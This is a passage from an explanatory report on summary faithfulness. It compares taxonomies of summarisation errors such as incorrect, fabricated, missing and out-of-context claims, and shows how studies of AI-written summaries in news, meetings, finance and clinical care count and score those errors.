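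Ten models, all now old, wrote the summaries. The four older ones were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. The six newer ones, tested in March 2025, were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

The researchers looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

- *Generic* conclusions describe a whole category without a number or quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
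- *Present-tense* conclusions turn a past result into a standing truth. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
- *Action-guiding* conclusions turn a finding into a recommendation. One abstract described its results as supporting a Mediterranean diet for people who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach".

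A summary can omit several qualifications in one sentence. According to one abstract, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary omitted the dose, the duration and the placebo comparison, and described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

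Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. All of the ten models except GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models produced significantly more broad conclusions than the abstracts contained.

Peters and Chin-Yee also tried telling some of the models not to introduce any inaccuracies. This nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The medical abstracts show the effect clearly. Only 20% of the abstracts themselves had a broad conclusion, compared with these shares of the summaries:

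| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

The researchers suggest that the instruction may have worked like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that the instruction did not mention scope. "The treatment is effective" does not look like an inaccuracy unless the model compares it with what the study tested.

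Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models with human experts, who had already summarised the 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds differ from probability. For example, an increase from 20% to 55% of summaries would multiply the odds by about 4.9 but the probability by only 2.75. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. Press officers might have done worse than the experts, because they have more reason to exaggerate.

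These figures measure wording, not how many summaries would mislead someone. A change of tense counted even if the finding was well established. The researchers acknowledge that broad conclusions are sometimes justified, but argue that a summary should keep the scope of the original. Action-guiding conclusions fit the out-of-context type less well than the other two, because a recommendation that is not in the source is an addition.

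The study's publicity left out some context. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that the models produce inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases. That figure comes from one model, LLaMA 3.3 70B, summarising medical abstracts under the instruction that backfired. It counts conclusions that were broader than the original, not conclusions shown to be false.

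Models may broaden findings partly because they overestimate how much the original wording covers. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and two leading language models interpret generic statements, and suggests that models may read them more broadly than the writers intended.

### Do newer systems still do this?

The closest later test concerns research reports rather than summaries of single papers. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that search for documents and write a report with citations, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For each main conclusion, the method gathers evidence for and against it from the cited documents. A judge model then scores the conclusion from 1 to 5, where 1 means that it matches the evidence.

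A score of 3 or more means that the conclusion materially overstates the evidence. On each of the four test sets, at least 22% of every system's conclusions scored this high, and 85–93% of Gemini Deep Research's did. One common fault was "scope expansion", where a system presented a result from a particular setting as a general claim. The rates are approximate, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge model's scores of 3 or more.

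In this test, instructions to match claims to the evidence helped, especially when the model also had the full text of its sources:

| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The percentages are the shares of conclusions that scored 3 or more. The result shows that asking for more care does not always backfire. It does not overturn the 2025 result, because the models, task and instructions all differed.

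The full documents probably helped because the systems had opened few of the sources they cited. Luna opened only 19% of them and Sonnet 5 opened only 2%. For the rest, the systems relied on search results, so they couldn't keep any qualification that those results left out.

Even a faithful summary can overstate a paper if the model sees only the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a language model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section, where authors tend to be more cautious. The study tested only one model and a small set of journals.

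More recent models also overstate what papers cover, but they can often catch the mistake in a separate check. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. The models claimed 43 times that an earlier paper had answered a question or come close. In 34 of these cases, the paper differed from the question in several important respects, such as its setting or method. When Zyskind asked the models to check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 claims. Checking each sentence of a summary against its source in a similar way might restore limits that the summary left out, although Zyskind did not test summaries.

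### Opinions that become facts

A summary that leaves out who said something can make an opinion look like a fact. "The failures were due to a faulty seal" omits that the supplier blamed the seal and that Dana passed this on. The supplier may be right, but it may also prefer to blame one cheap part rather than the whole design. A reader who knows the explanation came from the supplier can take that into account. *DIAL-SUMMER* calls this error "viewpoint distortion".

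Journalists have particular reason to worry about it, because they need to know who made each claim. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, collected 300 news articles, court documents and academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. They put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. The questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases, and the tools received 10, 100 or 300 documents at a time. (ChatGPT could not take 300.)

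Of the 40 answers, 30% contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. The typical fault was overconfident interpretation, which took two main forms. In the first, which the researchers call "attribution drift", a tool turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok, and sometimes a tool wrote "is seen as" without saying by whom. In the second, the tools added descriptions of the documents, such as "written for a general audience", that had no basis in the text.

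Attribution drift is out-of-context information because the opinion is in the source and the answer only leaves out whose opinion it is. The remark about a general audience is fabricated. A journalist would therefore correct the first error by restoring the senator's name and the second by deleting the remark.

Hagar and colleagues slightly overstate their conclusion that the tools invented interpretations rather than facts. They also found several made-up quotations, and ChatGPT described the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the document it cited did not mention. The study is also small, with one topic and one person marking the answers, so it is better evidence that attribution drift happens than of how often it happens.

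### How broadcasters graded missing context

A much larger study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, asked journalists to grade context directly. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers to questions about the news. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

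The journalists considered whether each answer gave enough context, and the relevant points of view, for a non-expert to understand it. They could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An issue was significant if it materially affected that aspect of the answer.

By this standard, 14% of the answers had significant issues with context. Copilot had the highest rate, at 23%, and the others were at about 10%. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot gave the shortest answers. The journalists graded separately whether answers distinguished opinion from fact, and 6% of answers had significant issues with this.

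Several examples match the types of loss in the pump meeting:

- *A lost hedge.* Soon after an earthquake in Myanmar, the US Geological Survey's forecast gave a 35% probability of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Perplexity repeated the range and added that nobody had officially confirmed it, but did not explain that it was a forecast rather than a count.
- *A lost speaker.* Copilot presented the White House's explanation of how it had calculated tariffs as fact, although several economists had disputed it.
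- *A lost date.* Copilot wrote that a trial of a bird flu vaccine was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006.
- *A lost group.* ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. In fact, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29 in detail. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%.

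The 14% covers plain omissions as well as out-of-context information as defined here. One answer about the recovery of a sunken yacht, for example, left out a diver's death. The figure also excludes some lost context, because the report lists the old vaccine trial under accuracy. Rates for individual broadcasters ranged from 4% to 24%, perhaps partly because some journalists graded more strictly than others. The assistants also answered questions using sources they found themselves, rather than summarising a text supplied by a user.

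### Out of context, incorrect or missing?

If the April test fails, someone who has read only "Priya said the team might order 500 units" may wrongly expect an order. An evaluator could reasonably give this error any of three labels.

The error could be called *missing information* because every word in the sentence is accurate and the only fault is that something was left out. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the broadcasters' report, classifies the weather example as omitted detail for much the same reason. However, an editor can't tell from this label which sentence misleads. If the summary had left out Priya's remark altogether, the buyer would not have expected an order.

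The sentence about the pumps could be called *incorrect information* because the record supports only "the team might order if the test passes", not "the team might order". Leaving out the condition can do as much harm as a wrong number to a buyer who acts on the sentence. The toolkit also has a category for this under accuracy, "inaccurate scope or generalization". In one of its examples, an answer gave the number of bird flu cases in the UK as the total for "the UK and Europe". But that answer wrongly added Europe, whereas the sentence about the pumps has no wrong value to replace.

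*Out of context* is a useful label for this error because evaluators can find it only by reading the rest of what Priya said. If they just search the record for "500", they will find the number, the units and Priya's name, and may mark the sentence as correct.

An evaluator can distinguish out-of-context, incorrect and missing information by trying to repair the summary. If adding back words from the source makes a sentence accurate, the sentence is out of context. "The team will order 500 units if the April test passes" is incorrect because "will" has to be changed to "might". If the summary has no sentence to repair, the information is missing.

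Under this rule, the weather example gets two labels, because adding that researchers could investigate only 29 events would restore the lost context but not correct the claim that all 219 were "analysed". That word would still have to change to "recorded".

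## How do the five types match published classifications, and where do they overlap?

No published classification appears to use exactly these five types. They are a plain-language grouping with no particular author, and researchers draw the same distinctions in several other ways.

Two clinical schemes disagree about whether fabrication is a kind of incorrect information or the reverse. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* treats fabrication as one form of "incorrect information". *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023) instead treats "modifying existing facts to be incorrect" as one form of "fabricated information". Changing a dose from 10 mg to 20 mg would count as fabrication only in the 2023 scheme, so a reader can't compare two papers' fabrication rates without checking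 their definitions.

### FRANK's seven types

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) based the error types in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* on linguistics. They started with frame semantics, which describes a statement as an event or relation with participants and circumstances, and added theories of how sentences connect. They then identified what could go wrong at each level.

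Their examples use a short text about vaccines. It says that the US regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after a 2014 outbreak. It adds that scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA before they could run successful trials, and that trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started.

- *Relation error*: the verb is wrong. The FDA "rejected" the Ebola vaccine.
- *Entity error*: a participant is wrong. The FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019.
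- *Circumstance error*: the time, place or manner is wrong. The approval came in 2014.
- *Coreference error*: a pronoun points to the wrong thing or to nothing. A sentence begins "They say", but the summary has not mentioned any people.
- *Discourse link error*: the order or cause is wrong. The trials come before the sequencing.
- *Out of article error*: the article does not contain the information. China has started trials.
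- *Grammatical error*: the sentence is too garbled to check.

Annotators applied the scheme to 2,250 summaries of news articles by systems that are now obsolete, and only about 1% of the errors fitted none of the seven types. That figure excludes omissions, because the annotators judged each summary one sentence at a time and had no way to record what it left out.

*Hallucination Diversity-Aware Active Learning for Text Summarization* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) merges FRANK's error types into three groups: errors within a statement, errors in how statements connect, and content that a reader cannot verify. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to apply FRANK's labels to about 100,000 summaries, but renames "out of article" errors "out of context".

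In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) kept six of the types and dropped grammatical errors, which they consider a matter of fluency. They used language models to insert errors of each type into accurate summaries, then trained and tested error detectors on the results.

These schemes don't assign lost context to a single category. FRANK lists modality, which includes words such as "might", among a statement's circumstances, so a dropped "might" should be a circumstance error. But when Bai and colleagues changed "The company forecast growth" to "The company grew", they labelled it a relation error, and when they shortened "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue", they labelled it an entity error. Each of these changes removes a qualification from the source's claim, and the five types would class all three as out-of-context information.

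### Two schemes for meetings

Researchers who study meeting summaries usually want to record omissions as well. In *What's under the hood*, Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024) collected six types of error from the research on such summaries: missing information, redundancy, wrong references, incorrect reasoning, hallucination and incoherence. They added linguistic inaccuracy and structural disorganisation after finding both while annotating summaries.

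Their definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination overlap. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent what happened in the meeting, while extrinsic ones introduce new events or contradict the meeting. A summary that moved the pump test from March to February would fit both definitions, since it misrepresents the test and contradicts the meeting.

Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024), in *What's Wrong?*, revised the list after annotators reported that some definitions overlapped. They merged intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination into one type and split omission into two types, one for topics the summary leaves out and one for topics it covers in too little detail. They also added irrelevance, because the earlier types covered missing or incorrect information but not unrelated material, which the models often included. The revised list has nine types.

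In the revised study, 169 of the 200 summaries contained at least one error. Of these, 162 left out a relevant topic entirely, 124 contained a hallucination and 38 had a coreference error, a category that includes remarks credited to the wrong person. Annotators using FRANK would have missed the most common error, the omission of a relevant topic. However, the systems were old and could write only about 200 tokens on meetings that averaged 9,000 words, so they had to leave out much of the content.

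### Ten categories for financial summaries

A scheme from September 2026 divides errors more finely. The researchers behind *From Tokens to Semantics*, who work at the bank BNY, had a language model write fictional financial texts, most of them with traps for one of ten kinds of error. Some examples show how specific the categories are:

- *Merging claims*: a bank expands its equities desk in London and opens a fixed-income operation in Frankfurt. A careless summary might put both businesses in both cities.
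- *Over-generalisation*: use of digital advice tools rises 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in one quarter. A summary might report a 12% rise everywhere.
- *Omission of qualifiers*: a company "may acquire" another. A summary might say that it will.
- *Detail fabrication*: the text mentions "a major US bank" without naming it. A summary might supply a name.

The other six are entity swap, numerical error, negation flip, temporal confusion, causal fabrication and unsupported inference. GPT-4.1 checked the summaries and gave each false claim one label, so a summary with more than one false claim could receive several labels.

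Some of the ten categories still overlap. A wrong date, for example, fits the definitions of both numerical error and temporal confusion. The scheme has no category for a plain omission because it defines a hallucination as a claim in the summary. "Omission of qualifiers" applies only when the summary keeps a claim but drops a qualifier such as "may".

### How the schemes line up

The matches below are approximate, since none of the schemes draws its boundaries in quite the same places as the five types.

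| Type | FRANK | Eight-type meeting scheme | Nine-type meeting scheme | Financial scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Relation, entity, circumstance | Hallucination | Hallucination | Numerical error, negation flip, temporal confusion (dates) |
| Confused | Entity (swaps), coreference, discourse link | Wrong references, structural disorganisation, some hallucination | Coreference, structure, some hallucination | Entity swap, merging claims, causal fabrication, temporal confusion (order) |
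| Missing | **No category** | Missing information | Partial omission, total omission | **No category** |
| Fabricated | Out of article | Hallucination, incorrect reasoning | Hallucination | Detail fabrication, unsupported inference |
| Out of context | **No single category** | **No single category** | **No single category** | Omission of qualifiers, over-generalisation |
| *Outside the five types* | Grammatical error | Redundancy, incoherence, linguistic inaccuracy | Redundancy, incoherence, language, irrelevance | None |

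(Some schemes also record where an error occurs, as *DIAL-SUMMER* does by separating errors about speakers and turns from errors within a turn.)

The last row of the table contains mostly writing faults. A summary of the pump meeting that mentions the faulty seal twice wastes the reader's time but does not misrepresent the record. The same is true of an irrelevant detail, such as the opening time, unless it takes the place of something the reader needed. The five types are therefore enough for checking whether a summary is faithful, but not for judging whether it is well written. Bad grammar can affect faithfulness too, because a reader may take a garbled sentence to mean something false.

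### Where the five types overlap

Incorrect and fabricated information can overlap. The 12 in "12 of 40 runs" is both wrong and invented, so an annotator could call it extrinsic, as Maynez and colleagues did with the first name "Nigel". Under the five types, both errors count as incorrect information, because each replaces a detail in the source instead of adding one.

This distinction is easier to apply to planted errors than to real ones. To create out-of-article errors, Bai and colleagues added unsupported details to accurate sentences without replacing anything. GPT-4o correctly labeled 36 of the 38 test cases, but only 14% of the out-of-article errors that people had marked in FRANK's summaries. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because many of those summaries had several kinds of error and models tend to name only one.

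FRANK's entity error can cover both confused and incorrect information, because its definition does not depend on where the wrong name comes from. "Dana asked for a second supplier" and "Tom asked for a second supplier" could both be entity errors. Under the five types, the first is confused, because Dana was at the meeting, and the second is incorrect, because the record mentions no Tom.

This makes it hard to convert published counts to the five types. Bai and colleagues created their entity errors by swapping in something else from the same document or by shortening a phrase until it became too broad. The swaps would count as confused information and the shortened phrases as out-of-context information. None would count as incorrect information, even though that type sounds like the obvious equivalent of "entity error".

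**Missing and out of context.** Every out-of-context claim has something missing, so the two types differ in how the omission affects the remaining sentences. Zhang and colleagues faced a similar problem with summaries made of copied sentences. One of their categories covered sentences that lacked necessary context, such as one that began with "but" when the summary had dropped whatever came before. Another covered any other selection of sentences that left the annotator with a wrong impression. They considered both less serious than a false connection between two sentences.

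The coreference category in the nine-type meeting scheme also overlaps with several of the five types. It covers attributing a remark to the wrong person, which is confused information, and leaving out a person the summary needed to mention, which may be either missing or out-of-context information.

### Choosing one main label

An evaluator who wants to count errors needs a rule for these cases. One option is to split the summary into claims, pick out the faulty ones and ask the following questions about each, stopping at the first "yes":

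1. Would the claim become accurate if the evaluator put back a condition, hedge, speaker, date or scope from the source and changed nothing else? If so, it is *out of context*.
2. Is the claim already accurate, so that the only fault is something the summary leaves unsaid? If so, the label is *missing*.
3. Does every part of the claim appear in the source as the same kind of thing, such as a count or a date? If so, it is *confused*.
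4. Has something that is not in the source replaced something that is? If so, it is *incorrect*.

If all four answers are "no", the claim is *fabricated*. An omission that affects no particular claim is also *missing*. A dropped "not" counts as a changed value rather than a lost hedge, so "A decision was made" is still *incorrect*.

Three sentences about the pump meeting show how the questions work.

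*"Dana said the supplier blamed a cracked housing."* This claim could be incorrect or fabricated, because the record never mentions a housing. It is not accurate, and restoring context would not help. But the cracked housing has replaced the faulty seal in the record, so the answer to question 4 is "yes" and the claim is incorrect.

The summary sentence "Dana blamed a faulty seal" is out of context under question 1, because restoring three words gives the accurate sentence "Dana said the supplier blamed a faulty seal". It resembles confused information because Dana, the blame and the seal are all in the record, but the supplier did the blaming.

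The sentence *"Marco reported on the March test"* could be missing or out-of-context information, because a reader might assume that the test went well. The sentence is accurate, and the two failures it omits are what Marco reported, not a condition or limit on something the sentence says. It therefore counts as missing information under question 2.

The order of the questions is partly arbitrary. If question 3 came first, the sentence about Dana would be labelled "confused", and that label would also fit the record. Asking about context first is practical because it identifies the errors that an editor can fix by adding a few words. Two teams that used different orders would get different counts from the same summaries, so they should publish the order with their results.

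### Allowing several labels

Alternatively, annotators could choose every label that fits. Pagnoni and colleagues allowed this for each sentence, mainly because one sentence can contain several errors. This approach would also let an annotator mark "Dana blamed a faulty seal" as both confused and out of context. Under the single-label rule, a count of misattributed remarks would miss that sentence.

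Giving a sentence several labels makes scoring harder, though. When Bai and colleagues tested detectors on FRANK, they found so many overlapping labels that they reduced their main comparison to "hallucinated" or "factual". In their own data, they assumed that one error usually dominates a sentence. A user corrects that error, then reruns the checker to find any others.

Splitting sentences into claims reduces the need for multiple labels, because most claims contain only one error. When a claim contains more than one, an evaluator can record a second label but count only the main one in the totals. The second labels would also help identify unclear definitions. If annotators often paired "confused" with "out of context", for example, those two definitions would need a clearer boundary.

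### How much detail is worth having?

Some clinical studies use only three categories. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* divides errors into inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, which covers summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, uses contradictions, unsupported assertions and omissions. Both sets correspond roughly to intrinsic errors, extrinsic errors and omissions.

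Three categories may be enough to compare two systems, but they are less useful for improving either one. A wrong dose and a diagnosis taken from another patient could both count as contradictions, but a developer might fix the dose with a number check and the diagnosis with better speaker identification.

On one of FRANK's two sets of news articles, newer systems made fewer errors than older ones, mostly because they got more verbs, names and circumstances right. Wrong pronouns and wrong links between sentences made up a larger share of the remaining errors. FRANK's finer labels show this pattern, which a single error rate would have hidden. Xia and colleagues chose training examples that covered all three of their error groups, so that a model would not improve on one kind of error while continuing to make the others.

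People agree less when the error categories are more detailed. Three annotators judged each sentence in FRANK. Their agreement on whether a sentence contained an error was 0.58 on the *kappa* scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the type of error was 0.39, even though that figure covers only sentences that all three considered wrong. Oh and colleagues report agreement below 0.5 across existing collections with detailed human labels.

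Detailed types may still help people decide the simpler question of whether a sentence is wrong. Pagnoni and colleagues compared their annotators' majority verdict with an expert's on 201 sentences and found agreement of 0.86. Earlier work without such types had reached 0.65. They say the types made the decision more objective, but their annotators also had training, a qualifying test and regular checks.

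Agreement between annotators may depend as much on how the question is asked as on the number of types. The eight-type meeting study reports average agreement of 0.81 on a similar scale, and the nine-type study reports 0.78. In the eight-type study, annotators answered a separate yes-or-no question about each type for a whole summary, and they met regularly to discuss disagreements. Overlapping definitions cause the most trouble when annotators must choose one type for a particular sentence, which they did not have to do in this study.

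Models also do better with fewer categories. On the test set that Bai and colleagues built, GPT-4o's average accuracy rose as they merged the labels:

| Labels | GPT-4o | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Six error types and "no error" | 64.7% | 14.3% |
| Three broad groups and "no error" | 81.8% | 25% |
| "Hallucinated" or "no error" | 90.0% | 50% |

Part of the rise occurs because guessing is easier with fewer categories. The rest depends on which types the researchers merge. GPT-4o labelled 12 of the 29 circumstance errors as relation errors, which no longer counts as a mistake once both types are in the same group. DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled 38 of the 64 coreference errors as entity errors, which still counts as a mistake because the broad groups keep those types separate. The five types would treat most coreference and entity errors as confused information, but nobody appears to have measured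 how well people or models agree on the five types, so that advantage is only a prediction.

Merging labels cannot help when a checker misses the error altogether. GPT-4o passed 18 of the 30 discourse link errors as accurate. Training with detailed labels might help with this. Bai and colleagues trained one version of their detector with all the error types and another with only "hallucinated" and "no error". On FRANK's summaries, the detailed version was better at the yes-or-no question, by 80.8% to 72.0%. They attribute the gain partly to the evidence and explanations that the detailed version learned to give, so the labels may not deserve all the credit. (Listing error types in a model's instructions, as Xu, Su and colleagues propose in *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries*, is a different technique.)

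An evaluator can classify errors broadly first and in more detail later. In the emergency department study, reviewers marked each error as an inaccuracy, a hallucination or an omission and added comments, which the researchers later sorted into finer groups. With the five types, annotators could similarly record whether a claim misrepresents the source, adds to it or leaves something out, and then choose one of the five labels and note the evidence. If they disagreed about the label, the broad count would still be usable, and an editor could use the notes to see what to fix.

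## How are error types turned into scores?

Turning error types into a score takes five steps:

1. Choose the unit to count, which can be a claim, a sentence or a whole summary.
2. Label each unit as correct or as one of the error types.
3. Count the faulty units and divide by the total.
4. Weight the errors by severity, or count serious and minor ones separately.
5. Report the score together with the choices behind it.

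Here is a five-sentence summary of the pump meeting, with a label for each sentence:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| "Marco reported that the March test of the new pump failed on 12 of 40 runs." | Incorrect |
| "Dana asked for a second supplier." | Confused |
| "The pump is made in Turin." | Fabricated |
| "Priya said the team might order 500 units." | Out of context |
| "Dana said the supplier blamed a faulty seal." | Correct |

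Only one of the five sentences is correct, so the summary is 20% faithful. But an evaluator might not count the out-of-context sentence as an error, because Priya did say those words. The score would then be 40%, and a reader who saw only the percentage couldn't tell which rule the evaluator had used.

The choice of unit matters even more. The first sentence contains four claims: Marco reported the result, the test took place in March, it had 40 runs, and 12 of them failed. Only the last is false. If the sentence about the seal contains two claims and the others contain one each, the summary has nine claims, four of them faulty.

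| Unit | Share with an error | Share if the out-of-context sentence passes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole summary | 100% (1 of 1) | 100% (1 of 1) |
| Sentence | 80% (4 of 5) | 60% (3 of 5) |
| Claim | 44% (4 of 9) | 33% (3 of 9) |

A per-sentence score also depends on punctuation. If the writer joined the four faulty sentences with "and", the summary would have one faulty sentence and one correct one, and its faithfulness score would rise from 20% to 50%. Counting claims avoids this problem, but evaluators can split the same sentence into different numbers of claims, which can also change the score.

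None of these figures reflects the missing decision.

### FineSurE's three scores

Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, deal with omissions by giving them a separate score. Their method has four steps:

1. *List the key facts.* A key fact is a short sentence with a single piece of important information. People write the list if possible, and otherwise a language model extracts it.
2. *Check each sentence.* A judge model reads the source and the summary, then puts each summary sentence into one of nine categories: FRANK's seven error types, "other error" or "no error".
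3. *Match the key facts.* The judge model decides whether a reader could infer each key fact from the summary, and lists the sentences that support it.
4. *Calculate the scores.*

The formulas are:

Faithfulness = |*S*_fact| / |*S*|

Completeness = |*K*_matched| / |*K*|

Conciseness = |*S*_matched| / |*S*|

Here, *S* is the set of sentences in the summary and *S*_fact contains those with no error. *K* is the set of key facts and *K*_matched contains those that the summary covers. *S*_matched contains the sentences that carry at least one key fact. Bars around a set mean the number of items in it.

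In Song and colleagues' example, a summary has three sentences and the list has four key facts. One sentence is correct, so faithfulness is 33%. The summary covers three of the four key facts, so completeness is 75%. Two of the three sentences contain those facts, so conciseness is about 67%. At least one of those two sentences must therefore also contain an error.

To apply the method to the pump meeting, an evaluator might choose these key facts:

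- The March test failed on 2 of 40 runs.
- The supplier blamed a faulty seal.
- The team might order 500 units if the April test passed.
- Marco asked for a second supplier.
- The team made no decision.

The summary covers only the key fact about the seal. A reader can't infer that 2 runs failed from a sentence that gives the number as 12, or that the order depended on a test from a sentence that omits the test. Completeness is therefore 20%. Conciseness is also 20%, because only one sentence in five carries a key fact. A more lenient evaluator who accepted any sentence on the right subject would score both at 80%.

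The wrong number lowers all three scores because its sentence is unfaithful, the true figure is missing, and the sentence contains no key fact. Adding the scores together would penalise the same mistake three times. The missing decision lowers only completeness.

Keeping the scores separate is useful because a summary can do well on one and badly on another. "Marco asked for a second supplier" would be a perfectly faithful and concise summary of the meeting, but only 20% complete. Song and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they scored eight models' summaries of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo came first for faithfulness, GPT-4 Turbo for completeness and GPT-4o for conciseness, which a single average would have hidden.

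The completeness score also depends on who chooses the key facts. The method's completeness scores had a correlation of 0.69 with human scores when people wrote the lists of key facts, and 0.57 when GPT-4 extracted them. Some of that gap is unsurprising, because the human scores were based on the human lists.

### Four clinical studies

Clinical researchers have used several different units, and their results look very different as a consequence.

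Asgari and colleagues calculated error rates as percentages of sentences. Two doctors checked each of 450 notes against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found that 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, or 1.47%, were unsupported. To measure omissions, the doctors went through the transcripts and marked 1,712 of 49,590 sentences, or 3.45%, as clinically relevant but absent from the note.

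There were about 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations per note, a ratio of nine to one. The omission percentage is only a little over twice the hallucination percentage because omissions are counted as a share of transcript sentences and hallucinations as a share of note sentences, and the transcripts had almost four times as many sentences as the notes.

The 1.47% is also an average over very different set-ups. In one experiment, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from each transcript and then wrote the note from that list. The 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total, while one of the best prompts led to only three. Another experiment tested clinicians' notes, which had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions. The researchers worked for Tortus AI, and their baseline prompts came from the company's product.

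*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* counted whole summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo each summarised doctors' notes from 100 visits to an emergency department in San Francisco. Two doctors in specialist training reviewed every summary, with these results:

| Summaries with at least one | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
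| Hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| Omission | 47% | 50% |
| *No error of any kind* | 33% | 10% |

An error counted as a hallucination only if its correct value did not appear in the original note; otherwise, it was an inaccuracy. This is close to the distinction between fabricated and incorrect information.

The hallucination rate is partly a result of redactions in the notes. The hospital had removed identifying details, and GPT-4 sometimes filled the gaps, for example by writing "headache" where the note had a redaction. These additions made up 15 of the 48 hallucinations that the reviewers described. The rate might be lower at a hospital that used its own unredacted notes.

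*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* counted fields on a checklist. It compared AI-generated and clinician-written summaries for 401 newborns in an intensive care unit in India. The checklist had 72 fields, such as the duration of antibiotics, and a judge model gave each one 1, 0.5 or 0 for accuracy, completeness and three other qualities. The AI-generated summaries had fewer errors of every type:

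| Error | AI-generated | Clinician-written |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1,010 | 2,703 |
| Unsupported assertions | 31 | 54 |
| Contradictions | 43 | 112 |

There are good reasons to doubt that the AI was as far ahead as this suggests. GPT-4o mini both wrote the summaries and graded them. The researchers also revised the prompts 15 times using feedback about omissions, whereas the clinicians wrote their summaries during routine work and got no such help. (The paper is also inconsistent about hallucination. Its tables favour the AI by 0.95 to 0.78, but its discussion puts the AI behind, at 0.692 to 0.738.)

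The paper reports 3.5 omissions per 100 fields for the AI and 9.4 for the clinicians. Both rates use all 28,872 possible fields as the denominator, although many fields did not apply to every baby. For each quality, the researchers could compare only about 2,600 to 3,100 fields. Dividing by those smaller numbers would make both rates roughly nine to eleven times as high but would not change the ratio between them.

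The most recent of the four studies counted much smaller units. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports on a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, who evaluated a summarisation tool built into the Epic patient-record system at seven hospitals. An automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 "atomic content units", roughly equivalent to claims, and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations. The researchers had checked the detector against physicians on only five summaries, and they agreed on 96.95% of the 295 units.

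The tool used an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Much of a patient's record does not belong in a summary, so the unused share is not an omission rate, although Yesil Science describes the tool as ignoring more than 94% of the record.

### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

Side by side, the headline figures seem to describe tools of wildly different quality:

| Setting | Unit | Hallucinated or unsupported | Omitted |
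|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | Sentence | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Emergency department (GPT-4) | Summary | 42% of summaries | 47% of summaries |
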